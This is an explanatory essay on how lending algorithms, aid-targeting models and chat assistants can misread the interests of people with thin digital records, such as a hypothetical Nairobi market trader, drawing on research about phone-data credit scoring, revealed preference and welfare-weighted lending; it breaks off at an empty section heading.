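# How AI systems can serve people with few digital records without misreading their interests

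## What thin records are and how interests get misread

A thin record is a set of data about a person that is too small or too incomplete to show how they live. Thin records are common in the informal economy, meaning work and trade outside registered firms, payrolls and tax records. People there often take payment in cash, borrow from relatives and share phones, and little of this is recorded digitally. AI systems therefore have to infer what these people need from very little data when lenders use algorithms to decide who gets a loan, when people ask chat assistants for advice about money, and when developers train models on data about what users seem to prefer.

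This population is large. Informal work made up 57.9% of employment worldwide in 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*, and the share has barely changed since 2015. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly nine in ten workers are informal. UN News (2026) puts the world total for 2026 at around 2.1 billion people. The Star (2026), citing the Kenyan government's latest economic survey, reports that 21.6 million people in Kenya had work outside small-scale farming in 2025. Only 3.5 million of them had formal jobs, leaving about 84% in informal work. The Kenya National Bureau of Statistics' *Kenya Facts and Figures 2026* (2026) lists 3.3 million wage jobs in the "modern sector", the jobs most likely to come with a payslip.

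Kenya also leads Africa in lending by phone. The World Bank's Findex survey interviewed about 145,000 adults in 141 economies during 2024. It found that 32% of Kenyan adults had borrowed from a mobile-money provider in the past year, and that 25% had borrowed only that way. (Mobile money is an account with a phone company; Kenya's dominant service is M-Pesa, run by Safaricom.) People who borrowed from mobile-money providers made up 86% of formal borrowers, according to Citizen Digital's *Bank borrowing in Kenya shrinks as many opt for mobile money loans*. But according to the World Bank's *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion* (2025), 81.9% of Kenyan adults borrowed from some source and 37.5% borrowed formally, so more than half of the country's borrowers that year used only informal sources.

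### One trader and two systems

Imagine a trader who sells second-hand clothes in a Nairobi market. Most customers pay in cash and a few by M-Pesa. She shares a smartphone with her sister, owes money to her brother, and pays every week into a savings group whose members take turns collecting the pot.

She sometimes uses digital credit, small short-term loans that an algorithm approves and that she receives and repays by phone. Robinson, Park and Blumenstock (2022), in *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies*, quote a common description of these loans as "instant, automated and remote". M-Shwari, the best-known Kenyan product, lends for up to 30 days, charges 7.5% a month and scores applicants on their mobile-money use.

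Lenders without Safaricom's data have to reconstruct it from users' phones. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes how they do this, based on nine months of fieldwork in 2025 among Nairobi start-ups, banks and phone companies. M-Pesa sends a text message after every transaction. With the user's permission, a loan app copies these messages, and software sorts them into income, bills, airtime, betting and other loans. A product lead at one bank conceded that the reconstruction is not fully accurate. The lender also uses the SIM number, an identifier for the handset and any records held by a credit bureau (a company that collects repayment histories). A chat assistant has far less information, mostly what the trader types.

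| Part of the trader's life | Lender's model | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cash sales at the stall | Nothing | Only what she mentions |
| M-Pesa receipts and bills | Most of them, from text messages | Only what she mentions |
| Debt to her brother | Nothing, unless the money moved by phone | Only what she mentions |
| Savings group | Her payments in, but not whose turn it is to collect | Only what she mentions |
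| Who is holding the phone | A SIM number and a handset identifier | An account that her sister may also use |
| What a loan was for | Usually nothing | Her reason, if she gives one |
| How the month went afterwards | Repayment or default | Nothing, unless she comes back |

### Behaviour, preference and interests

The trader's behaviour is what she does and, unlike her preferences and interests, it leaves a record. Her preferences are what she would choose among the options she knows about. Her interests are whatever makes her life go better, whether or not she chooses it.

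People's records and choices often match their interests, but not always. A trader may repay a loan on the due date by leaving her stall half stocked, and her record for that month will look excellent. Or she may take a loan without knowing its terms, in which case her choice is weak evidence that she would want the loan on those terms. Robinson and colleagues cite research in Malawi in which only a third of potential borrowers knew the interest rate or the due date, or were aware that late fees existed.

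### Three errors

The most familiar error comes from having too little data. Nobody can tell from a dozen text messages whether a business is failing or just had a bad month, so an estimate based on them is noisy, and more messages would improve it. There is room to add data in Kenya. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite an unpublished report for the World Bank and its private-sector arm, the IFC, which found only 40% of small firms in credit-bureau data and estimated that alternative data, such as call records and mobile-money payments, could raise the figure to 75%. A related error is to treat having no credit history as having a bad one. One practitioner told the researchers that lacking a credit history doesn't make a first-time applicant a bad borrower, and that in Kenya having no formal credit is culturally a good sign.

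Data missing in a pattern is harder to repair, because more data of the same kind doesn't fill the gap. The trader's phone loans arrive as text messages and most of her sales do not, so her record shows her debts but little of the trade that pays them. A longer record would only raise a model's confidence in that picture. Some groups of people are also missing from the data more than others. In the World Bank's figures, 54.9% of Kenyan adults own a smartphone, but only 48.8% of women and 35.1% of adults in the poorest two-fifths of households do. An app that copies messages off a smartphone collects nothing from people without one. Kenyan women are 16 percentage points less likely than men to borrow from a mobile-money provider, according to Findex figures carried by MyJoyOnline, so fewer of them build up a repayment history there. The samples of digital borrowers that Robinson and colleagues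 reviewed were also unusually educated, with averages of 10.8 to 14.2 years of schooling, compared with a national average of 6.6 years in Kenya.

Phone sharing can lead a system to misread people, and it is most common in rural areas and among poorer people in towns. One Nairobi start-up tagged each handset to check whether several people were borrowing on it, and counted that as a sign of risk. A data scientist there gave the example of one device used for 20 applications in ten days under four phone numbers, which may well be fraud. But two sisters who share a phone can produce a weaker version of the same pattern. Phone companies also resell numbers after a period of disuse, so a new owner can be linked to a stranger's default. An engineer who had worked at a large phone company described numbers with six or seven previous owners, most of whom had used digital loans.

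Predicting the wrong target is a different kind of error, and it remains even when the record is complete and accurate. Lenders train their models to predict repayment, which they can observe and which keeps them in business. When someone uses the resulting score to judge whether a loan is good for the trader, repayment becomes a proxy, a measured quantity used in place of the one that matters. More data will improve the prediction of repayment, but repayment will still be standing in for benefit. Only loan trials can settle how closely the two are related.

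### What a choice reveals

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices, a method called revealed preference. A choice shows only what a person preferred among the options they had. Eating at the only restaurant open at midnight, for example, is weak evidence that someone likes its food.

Suppose the trader borrows KSh 1,000 for a month, at a charge of KSh 100, to buy stock that she sells for KSh 300 more than she paid. The savings group's pot goes to another member this month, and she has no other savings. Without the loan she couldn't buy the stock, so borrowing leaves her KSh 200 better off. But the designers of a model see her weekly payments to the group and assume that she could have used savings instead. On that assumption, she gave up KSh 100 just to hold on to her cash, and the model classifies her as impatient.

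The standard noisy-choice formula makes the dependence on options exact. It describes people who pick better options more often than worse ones, though not always:

$$P(a \mid A) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_{b \in A} e^{\beta u(b)}}$$

Here $A$ is the set of options, $u(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the person, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick better options. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the best option.

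With value measured in hundreds of shillings and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives an 88% chance that the trader borrows when the model includes only her true options, borrowing (worth 2) and doing nothing (worth 0). If the model also includes savings that she does not have (worth 3), the chance drops to 26%. If she then borrows month after month, the obvious way to make the model fit these seemingly unlikely choices is to revise its estimate of her values. Suppose $k$ is how much she dislikes parting with cash, so that using savings is worth $3 - k$. Each month of borrowing raises the estimate of $k$. As $k$ grows, the predicted chance of borrowing rises back towards 88%, the same as for a patient trader with no savings.

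When nobody observes what options a trader has, a very impatient trader with savings and a patient trader without them leave nearly the same record, and a longer record doesn't make them easier to distinguish. A cap on borrowing might help the impatient trader but would cost the patient one KSh 200 a month. Designers can do better by treating the savings as uncertain. If a model starts at even odds that the trader has savings and holds her values fixed at the figures above, observing a single loan lowers the probability of savings to 23%. But the ambiguity returns if the model has to estimate her values and her options together.

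Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this mistake in general form. In their example, a robot watches a person buy a pack of peanuts, and what it should conclude depends on what else the person could have bought. They found that assuming the wrong set of options usually does harm. In the most extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst possible one given what they really want, and the robot moves strongly towards the opposite conclusion. The harm varies widely with the kind of mistake, so designers who cannot learn the true options may still be able to choose a less harmful assumption.

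### Preferences and errors of reasoning

Even a system that knew a person's options could misread their interests, because people make mistakes, and a mistake can look just like a preference. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) set aside the problem of thin records and imagined an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer must split that behaviour into a reward function, which gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which is the process that turns those values into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes.

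Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. The trader's monthly loan is consistent with her wanting profit and planning sensibly. It is equally consistent with her wanting nothing and borrowing by reflex, valuing each thing she does simply because she does it, or wanting to lose money and always choosing the action that least serves that aim.

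Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that absurd explanations are among the simplest available. Reversing both the planner and the reward also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, with the opposite desires. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify which biases a person has and how strong they are. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one can design a language to make any chosen explanation short. Without further assumptions, an observer who acts on a reward function that fits the behaviour cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

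Getting round the result requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. The noisy-choice formula is one such assumption. It treats errors as random, so it goes wrong when someone makes the same error repeatedly. Other researchers model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the person's preferences. People infer what others want every day and often agree, presumably because they share assumptions. But they don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an engineer and a market trader may have different ideas of what a sensible month looks like.

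Lenders make assumptions of this sort whether or not they write them down. The Nairobi start-up's first scoring model relied on the total money flowing through an applicant's accounts. The start-up assumed that people with a high turnover would surely repay a loan of KSh 500 because they could afford to. Borrowers repaid only about 20% of the loans. According to the data scientist, busy borrowers with five or six lenders did not much mind small penalties and paid when it suited them.

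There are five main views on how to serve someone like the trader. One is to use whatever records she leaves, because phone and payment data can help people get credit when banks would otherwise turn them away. Another is to predict whether a loan or service would benefit her, instead of predicting repayment. Some would rather ask her what she wants and what her options are. Others would fill the gaps in her record with data from people who resemble her. The most cautious view is to limit what anyone may infer about her and put protections in place before lending to her or advising her.

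## The case for reading phone and payment records

People without a bank history still use phones, and phone use leaves records. Supporters of reading those records argue that ignoring them doesn't help a trader who wants a loan, because the lender must then judge her on a credit-bureau file, which she may not have, or turn her away. A loan officer could interview her instead, but small loans rarely cover the cost. At M-Shwari's charge of 7.5%, a one-month loan of KSh 1,000 brings in KSh 75, which must cover defaults and running costs as well as any visit to her stall.

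The argument works only if ordinary phone use predicts repayment, including for people with no credit bureau file. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2019) tested this on customers of a South American phone company. They first circulated their results in 2015. Dozens of digital lenders now score applicants in similar ways.

### Phone bills as a test of credit scoring

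The company operated in a country where 34% of adults had bank accounts and 89% of households had mobile phones. It wanted to move some customers from prepaid to postpaid plans, which amount to credit because customers pay after they use the phone. The credit was worth about $30 a month. The data cover the 7,068 customers who accepted the offer. About 11% defaulted, meaning they were more than 15 days late with a bill. The company cut off their service and reported them to the credit bureau.

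Tests like this are hard to run because lenders see repayment only from the people they lend to. Researchers call this the missing-labels problem. Suppose a lender has always refused applicants who make few calls on working days. It has no repayment data on them, so it can't find out whether the rule was right, and a model trained on its past loans will lack the same data.

The phone company avoided much of this problem by being permissive about which customers it accepted, because it was still learning how risky different customers were. About 41% of the customers in the data had close to the worst possible bureau score, 26% had a perfect one and 15% had no file at all. Björkegren and Grissen could therefore take any stricter rule and count how many of the customers it would have accepted had defaulted. But they could test rules only on the kind of customer the company had invited. The company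 chose people who used their phones more than average, and they never obtained its exact selection rule.

### From call records to 5,500 indicators

The records included the time, length and cell tower of each call and text, and an identifier for the other party. They did not include the content of messages or the mobile-money payments that Kenyan lenders now rely on. For the median customer, they covered 16 weeks before the switch.

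Björkegren and Grissen turned these records into indicators in three steps. First they listed every event, such as a call, a text, a change of handset or a move between towers, with details such as the hour and whether it was a holiday. Next they added up the events by each detail to get totals such as calls per day or minutes spent talking to each contact. Finally they summarised each set of totals by its average, spread, trend and any repeating cycle. If the Nairobi trader rings her suppliers before every market day, her daily call counts will have a weekly cycle, while a salaried worker's phone use might follow a monthly one.

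The result was about 5,500 indicators for 7,068 people. With so many, some will match repayment by chance, so Björkegren and Grissen concentrated on behaviour with a plausible link to repayment, such as how steadily someone manages their spending on calls. They also expected such links to last longer, and knew that lenders distrust models they cannot understand. They left out the identities of customers' contacts because they were reluctant to let people's friends affect their chances of a loan.

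Rhythms in phone use were among the best single predictors of repayment, but some of these plausible links turned out to be artefacts of the data. No single indicator predicted much. The strongest had a correlation of 0.16 with repayment, compared with 0.07 for the credit bureau's summary score.

Customers also switched plans in different weeks, and the share who repaid varied from week to week. A model could do well by picking up signs of a good or bad week, which would be useless for judging next month's applicants. So Björkegren and Grissen also built models that learn only from differences between customers who switched in the same week. One version trains a separate random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged) on each week's customers and combines the forests.

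### How well the scores worked

For people with credit bureau files, models built on phone records reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for models built on the bureau files. For people without files, whom a bureau cannot score, the phone models reached 0.63 to 0.77.

| Model | People with bureau files | People without | Everyone, trained on earlier customers and tested on later ones |
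|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau data, random forest | 0.51 | – | 0.51 |
| Bureau data, regression | 0.57 | – | 0.55 |
| Phone data, random forest | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Phone data, regression | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Phone data within weeks, random forest | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Phone data within weeks, regression | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The last column is closest to a lender's real position, since lenders have to score new applicants with a model trained on earlier ones. In that column, the highest scores fall sharply, while the within-week forest's score changes little. Björkegren and Grissen had only one later period to test on and treat these results as a rough check. Still, about 0.6 seems a fairer figure for a working lender than 0.76. A score of 0.6 means the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer about six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

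Even a weak ranking can change who gets credit. Among people with bureau files, lending only to the half the bureau rated safer would have led to a default rate of 9.7%. Choosing the safer half with the most cautious phone model instead would have cut that to 8.3%. Applying the same phone-score cut-off to people without files would have given a default rate of 6.6%. A lender that charged M-Shwari's 7.5% and lost the whole loan at every default would break even at a default rate of about 7%, before other costs.

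The 6.6% figure is the best evidence for this view, because it describes people whom a lender relying on credit bureau files could not have approved. But some of the advantage existed before any scoring, since customers without files defaulted slightly less often than those with files (10% against 12%), as the Nairobi practitioner might have expected. The group without files was also small, with only 1,025 customers.

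It is less clear how much of this would carry over to the trader. She would be borrowing cash, whereas these customers stood to lose their phone service if they didn't pay. Light phone use may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. When Björkegren and Grissen deleted calls and texts to imitate lighter users, the scores began to get worse only at around $1 of spending a month. The trader and her sister share a phone, so they would get one score between them. The researchers argue that the score would still be an unbiased guide to the owner's repayment, as long as the way people share phones doesn't change between when the lender trains the model and when it uses it. They leave open how well the method would work in other countries and acknowledge that customers might game some indicators. The company later adopted a similar scoring system, so it presumably expected to make money from it. During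 the data collection, Grissen worked for the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, a firm that develops such scores.

### Borrowers with thin files in the United States

Alternative data have also helped some Americans whose credit scores understate how likely they are to repay. In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) studied Upstart, an online platform for personal loans that considers applicants' education and job history. The "invisible primes" are people with short credit histories and low scores who are nevertheless unlikely to default. The researchers compared Upstart's decisions with those of a model that did not use alternative data. Upstart had developed that model with the US consumer-finance regulator. Upstart also supplied the study's data and employed Carmichael.

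The version of *Invisible Primes* published in *Management Science* reports that Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject, and offers them lower interest rates. That approval rate implies that Upstart also rejects most of these applicants. The 2022 draft had a more striking figure, a 60% chance of rejection under the traditional model, but it applies only to borrowers with scores below 640 whom Upstart had already accepted. The published figure is more useful for measuring exclusion because it is a share of the people whom traditional models reject.

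The missing-labels problem also affects the evidence from Upstart. Among the loans that Upstart funded, Di Maggio and colleagues found no relationship between credit score and default for scores below 700, and took this as a sign that the scores miss something. But Upstart had approved these borrowers using its own model. Someone with a very low score probably had to look good in other ways to get a loan, and that alone could flatten the relationship. The comparison would be easier to interpret if Upstart had lent as permissively as the South American phone company.

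These borrowers are very different from people in the informal economy. Upstart's advantage over the traditional model was greatest for people with thin files, advanced degrees and salaried jobs. The platform automatically refused anyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 50%, a rule that makes sense only when the lender can establish someone's income. An American graduate in a first job has a thin credit file but also has a degree, an employer and a payslip. The Nairobi trader has none of these, and nobody, perhaps not even she, knows exactly what she earns. The published version's finding that the gains for invisible primes came mainly from the added data does seem to apply to her. A more sophisticated model helped more where credit reports were fuller, so a lender is unlikely to gain much from running a better algorithm on an empty file.

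*FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) found that transactions on a delivery app in Mexico predicted creditworthiness for people with no credit history. Building separate models for men and women made the allocation of credit fairer and reduced accuracy only slightly. However, this method can only score people who have used the app.

### Choosing who gets cash aid in Togo

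The same kind of data can help governments find people in need. In April 2020 Togo launched Novissi, an emergency programme that paid people by mobile money during the pandemic. The government had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, hadn't asked about wealth. It first used the occupations listed in the voter roll to find and pay informal workers in and around the capital. Later it worked with the charity GiveDirectly to reach the rural poor, and they had enough money to pay about 29% of people in the areas it chose.

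Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) designed the selection method and evaluated it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They used satellite images to estimate the wealth of each canton, the smallest administrative unit, and the programme focused on the poorest 100 of 397. Then they surveyed thousands of phone users about their assets and households, matched the answers to the users' phone records, and trained a model to predict poverty from phone use alone, so that they could score every subscriber.

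The researchers estimated each household's consumption from a dozen facts about it, because the phone survey did not measure spending or consumption. This method, called a proxy means test, accounted for about 48% of the variation in consumption in an earlier national survey. So in the rural programme, the model was using one proxy for consumption to predict another. The table shows the share of the poorest 29% whom each method would have missed in that programme and in a simulated national one, where the researchers could check the results against measured consumption.

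| Way of choosing recipients | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal occupation | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Proxy means test from a household survey | Not available | 37% |
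| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

Missing 53% of the poorest people is a poor result, but every other option open to the government in the rural programme was worse. Choosing people by informal occupation would have missed more of the poorest than drawing names at random. The government had picked that rule to reach people whom the lockdown had put out of work, who were not necessarily the poorest. Phone data compared less well with the alternatives in the national simulation, where paying farm workers would have done slightly better and a good household survey much better. But Togo had no such survey of the whole population and no time to carry one out. The programme is therefore a fair test of the claim that refusing to read phone records leaves people worse off, at least in an emergency.

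Besides being selected by the algorithm, people needed a phone, a recently used SIM card and a voter card, and they had to hear about the programme and register. In rural areas, 71% of men owned a phone but only 33% of women did. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of attempts succeeded, after an average of four tries. Aiken and colleagues found that the phone scores did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could check this only among households with phone records. When the model or phone data was about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were truly poor fell by 10% to 14%, which eliminated most of the gain over choosing recipients by district.

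### What later work found

Organisations have since used phone data to target aid in other places. In a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, delivery time fell from nine months to three and a half and operating costs fell by 40%, according to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*. Some affiliates of J-PAL, a research network that studies anti-poverty programmes, worked on the Togo project.

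A direct comparison in southern Bangladesh was less favourable to phone data. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, measured the consumption of about 5,000 households and tested how well three methods identified the poor. A proxy means test had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for phone data and 0.58 for meetings at which neighbours ranked each other's households. Households' own ratings of how well off they were also tracked consumption better than phone data did, though nobody in that survey stood to gain money by claiming to be poor.

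But surveys use money that could otherwise go to recipients, while scoring another household with an existing phone model costs almost nothing. Aiken and colleagues estimated that, at a typical survey cost of $4 per household, phone data do more good than a survey when a programme has less than about $15 to spend per household screened, based on results from Bangladesh, or less than about $51, based on results from Togo. The Togo threshold probably favours phone data, because that analysis left out households without matching phone records, while the Bangladesh analysis ranked them last for aid. Of 95 countries, 10 had budgets below the lower threshold and another 19 fell between the two. For the other 66, a survey was the better choice by either threshold.

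Recipients' opinions also matter. People in Bangladesh were 35 percentage points more likely to call selection by neighbours' meetings fair than to say the same of phone-based selection. The comparison is loose because the two programmes paid very different amounts at different times, and the researchers had told people almost nothing about how the phone method worked.

A randomised trial in Togo showed a more basic limit. In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) followed 49,083 people who qualified for the rural programme. A random 27,673 received five monthly payments of $13 to $15.50 straight away, and the rest were paid later. In a phone survey, those paid first reported slightly better food security and mental health, by 0.06 and 0.07 standard deviations. When the researchers instead estimated these gains by predicting each person's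 wellbeing from their phone records, they got considerably different results. Their models estimated long-term poverty about as well as earlier ones had, but were much worse at predicting food security and mental health.

Part of the difficulty was that the gains were small and almost everyone in the trial started out poor. But J-PAL describes a 2026 study that found the same pattern in data from four countries, with call and text records tracking lasting wealth better than they tracked hunger or distress. A lender's phone data might show that the Nairobi trader is better off than her neighbours, but not that repaying a loan left her short of food one month.

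## The case for predicting benefit instead of repayment

Repayment is only a proxy for benefit, so some economists and computer scientists want lenders to predict benefit instead. To do that, a lender needs to estimate the loan's treatment effect, which is the difference between a borrower's outcome with the loan and without it.

The Nairobi trader's KSh 1,000 loan left her KSh 200 better off because she had no savings to buy stock with. When it is her turn to collect the savings group's pot, she can buy the same stock with her own money, so borrowing leaves her worse off by the KSh 100 loan charge. The lender earns KSh 100 either way, and its records of the two loans are identical.

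Many other businesses face the same problem when they predict which customers are about to leave and offer them a discount. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) points out that a customer's likelihood of leaving matters less than whether the discount would change their decision.

A loan's effect on a person is harder to estimate than repayment because nobody can observe how the same person would fare both with and without the loan. A lender could approve everyone for a while to learn whether the applicants it would normally reject repay, but it would then have no data on how people fare without a loan. The safest evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a loan. Otherwise, borrowers may differ from non-borrowers in ways that also affect how well they do.

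### A profit score and a welfare score

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, worked out how to combine the two kinds of prediction. Each applicant gets a profit score $p$, the profit that the lender expects from approving them, and a welfare score $w$, the expected change in their welfare. The lender approves an applicant when

$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\, w \ge 0$$

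The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 (only profit counts) to 1 (only welfare counts). Suppose lending to applicant A would earn the lender a profit of 2 but reduce A's welfare by 0.5, while lending to applicant B would lose the lender 0.2 but increase B's welfare by 3.

| α | A's combined score | B's combined score | Who gets a loan | Total profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.2 | A | 2 | −0.5 |
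| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.12 | A and B | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | 2.68 | B | −0.2 | 3 |

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.1 costs the lender 0.2 in profit and adds 3 to welfare. Raising it further to 0.9 costs another 2 and adds only 0.5. Rolf and colleagues prove that returns generally diminish like this, because the rule first takes the welfare gains that cost the least profit. They call the resulting policies Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy gives more of both profit and welfare. The diminishing returns are the main attraction for a commercial lender, which may be able to help its customers a lot before it loses much profit.

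The weight $\alpha$ has no meaning until someone fixes the units. Profit is measured in shillings and welfare might be measured in points on a questionnaire, so a lender that sets $\alpha$ at 0.1 also decides, perhaps without noticing, how many shillings a point is worth.

Lenders have to work with predicted scores. Rolf and colleagues show that the rule still makes the best possible use of the predictions if they are well calibrated, meaning that applicants with a given pair of predicted scores bring that much profit and gain that much welfare on average. If the predictions are poorly calibrated, the average loss per applicant, measured by the combined score, cannot exceed $(1-\alpha)$ times the average error in the profit score plus $\alpha$ times the average error in the welfare score. Suppose B's true welfare gain is 1 instead of the predicted 3. At $\alpha = 0.1$, B's true combined score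 is −0.08, so approving B is a small mistake. The possible loss from errors in the welfare score grows with the weight on welfare, so a lender that gives welfare little weight risks little by using a rough welfare score.

Rolf and colleagues tested the method on data about fisheries and roughly 40,000 videos that YouTube had recommended, but not on loans. They found that YouTube could have substantially raised the average quality of those videos with almost no loss of viewer engagement.

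### Welfare scores for borrowers in Nigeria

*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) applies the method to a digital lender in Nigeria, using a trial in which the lender approved a random half of participants regardless of credit score. The data cover 1,618 new customers, surveyed about three months after they signed up. The researchers defined profit as what a customer repaid minus what they borrowed, which leaves out the lender's running costs. They measured welfare with an index of subjective well-being that combines a standard depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27, with one question about life satisfaction.

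They predicted both scores with generalised random forests, which extend the method that Björkegren and Grissen used on phone records. The generalised version can also estimate a treatment effect, essentially by comparing similar customers who did and didn't get a loan. Each forest had 1,000 trees.

Predicted profit rose with the customer's credit score, but the clearly positive effects on well-being were concentrated among customers with low scores, whom the lender would normally have refused. Under the policy that maximised profit, average predicted welfare was negative.

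At $\alpha = 0.1$, the lender would approve some customers who were unlikely to be profitable but who the model predicted would benefit greatly. According to the paper, giving up 0.1% of profit would raise average welfare by 11%, and giving up 1% would raise it by about 61%. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the lender would also turn away many profitable customers with no predicted benefit. Compared with $\alpha = 0.1$, profit would be 27% lower and welfare almost 300% higher.

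These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give their baseline. If the baseline is the profit-maximising policy, where average welfare is below zero, a 61% improvement shrinks the average loss but doesn't turn it into a gain.

The estimates for customers with high credit scores also look less reliable than those for customers with low ones. In the other half of the trial, the lender approved everyone whose score was above its usual threshold. As described, this made everyone above the threshold eligible for a loan in both halves, leaving no similar group without loans to compare them with. This problem doesn't affect the finding that low-scoring customers gained, but it does affect the finding that profitable customers gained nothing, which a lender would rely on to refuse them.

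Both scores also use a single piece of information, the customer's existing credit score. Two customers with the same credit score therefore always get the same welfare score, even if one of them is about to collect a savings group's pot. So the method as tested could not tell the trader's two situations apart. The results come closer to showing that this lender had set its cut-off too high for its customers' good, and the lender could get much of the benefit by lowering it. The customers were also unlike the trader. Three-quarters were men, and nearly all had a bank account and were the main user of their phone.

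The researchers caution that the data come from one setting, that three months is a short time and that their simple models make prediction errors. The paper appeared at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and no fuller version seems to have followed. *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), a journal article, reports the trial itself, but a list of Björkegren's papers on EconPapers, updated in August 2025, has nothing further on the scores.

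*Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users*, an account of the project by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, says that customers with positive welfare scores would also be more likely to repay. If that were true, lenders would face little trade-off between customers' welfare and profit. But the workshop paper estimates that the largest gains are among the customers least likely to be profitable.

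### How well anyone can predict who gains

A trial in Egypt gives stronger evidence that repayment is the wrong target. *Big Loans to Small Businesses* (Bryan, Karlan and Osman, 2023) reports the trial, which was run with the Alexandria Business Association, a large non-profit lender. The lender offered some randomly chosen borrowers loans four times the size of their previous ones, and the rest loans twice the size. On average, the larger loans made little difference. But they raised profits by 55% of the comparison group's average among the quarter of borrowers with the highest predicted gains, and cut profits by 52% among the quarter with the lowest.

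Loan officers would probably have picked the wrong people for large loans. They expected a large loan to raise the chance of default by nearly 45% for the borrowers who gained most, compared with 25% for those who lost, but Bryan and colleagues found no sign that the first group defaulted more. The officers had reason to be cautious, since they lost their incentive pay if repayment in their portfolio fell below 97%. Past success was also a misleading guide, because among borrowers who got the smaller loans, those a large loan would have harmed were earning more than those it would have helped. The lender later changed its officers' incentives to reflect the profitability of their whole portfolio.

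The trial also shows how much a lender may need to know to predict who will benefit. Using data that lenders normally collect, such as business performance and demographics, Bryan and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in who gained. They found differences only when they used psychological and cognitive tests, including 50 questions about attitudes. Borrowers who did badly with large loans were more likely to agree that they act first and worry about the consequences later. The researchers suspect that these borrowers were over-optimistic and took bigger risks when they had more money. A lender could ask the trader such questions, but the test would have to be very short for a phone loan of KSh 1,000, and applicants might learn which answers get loans.

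*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) tested for the same problem in five randomised trials, covering grants to very poor families in India, job training, class sizes, acupuncture and a treatment for sore throats after surgery. It compared picking the people with the largest predicted treatment effects to picking those likely to fare worst without help, much as Togo's programme picked the poorest.

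With the data the trials actually collected, predicting benefit clearly did better than helping the worst off only in the class-size trial. In the Indian trial, the closest of the five to the trader's circumstances, helping the worst off did at least as well at every level of bias that Sharma and Wilder introduced. They then simulated a much better model by giving it part of each person's real outcome in advance, and predicting benefit did better in all five trials. It usually still did better after they distorted the data to imitate the bias in ordinary records. The simulation probably overstates how well the approach works, because some of what looks like a large treatment effect is luck, and a model that sees part of the outcome can pick lucky people. Still, it suggests that the main obstacle to predicting benefit is too little information about each person.

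Lenders could also use predicted benefit to set the terms of a loan rather than to decide who gets one. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) considers giving structured repayment plans only to borrowers who would gain from them. It compares predictions from a full survey with predictions from five facts (age, gender, schooling, loan size and whether the person had pawned anything before), and concludes that the success of this targeting depends on how well the available facts predict how the plans would affect borrowers.

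A lender that hasn't run its own trial could learn from other people's. CGAP, a financial-inclusion research group based at the World Bank, reviewed 405 studies of credit. It advises lenders to check whether an applicant has an opportunity that would earn more than the loan costs and whether she would control the money, not only whether she is likely to repay. For the trader, that means asking what stock she would buy and who would decide how to spend the loan.

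The review also finds that gains are concentrated among people with business experience. It finds harm among very poor people who borrow repeatedly for everyday spending, first-time entrepreneurs who take large loans without support, and people facing repeated shocks under rigid repayment terms. This may still be compatible with the Nigerian result, since a low credit score isn't the same as poverty and more than a third of the Nigerian customers had been to university. But a lender that treated the Nigerian result as a general rule could lend more to people whom repeated borrowing harms.

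### What profit targeting would do at three lenders

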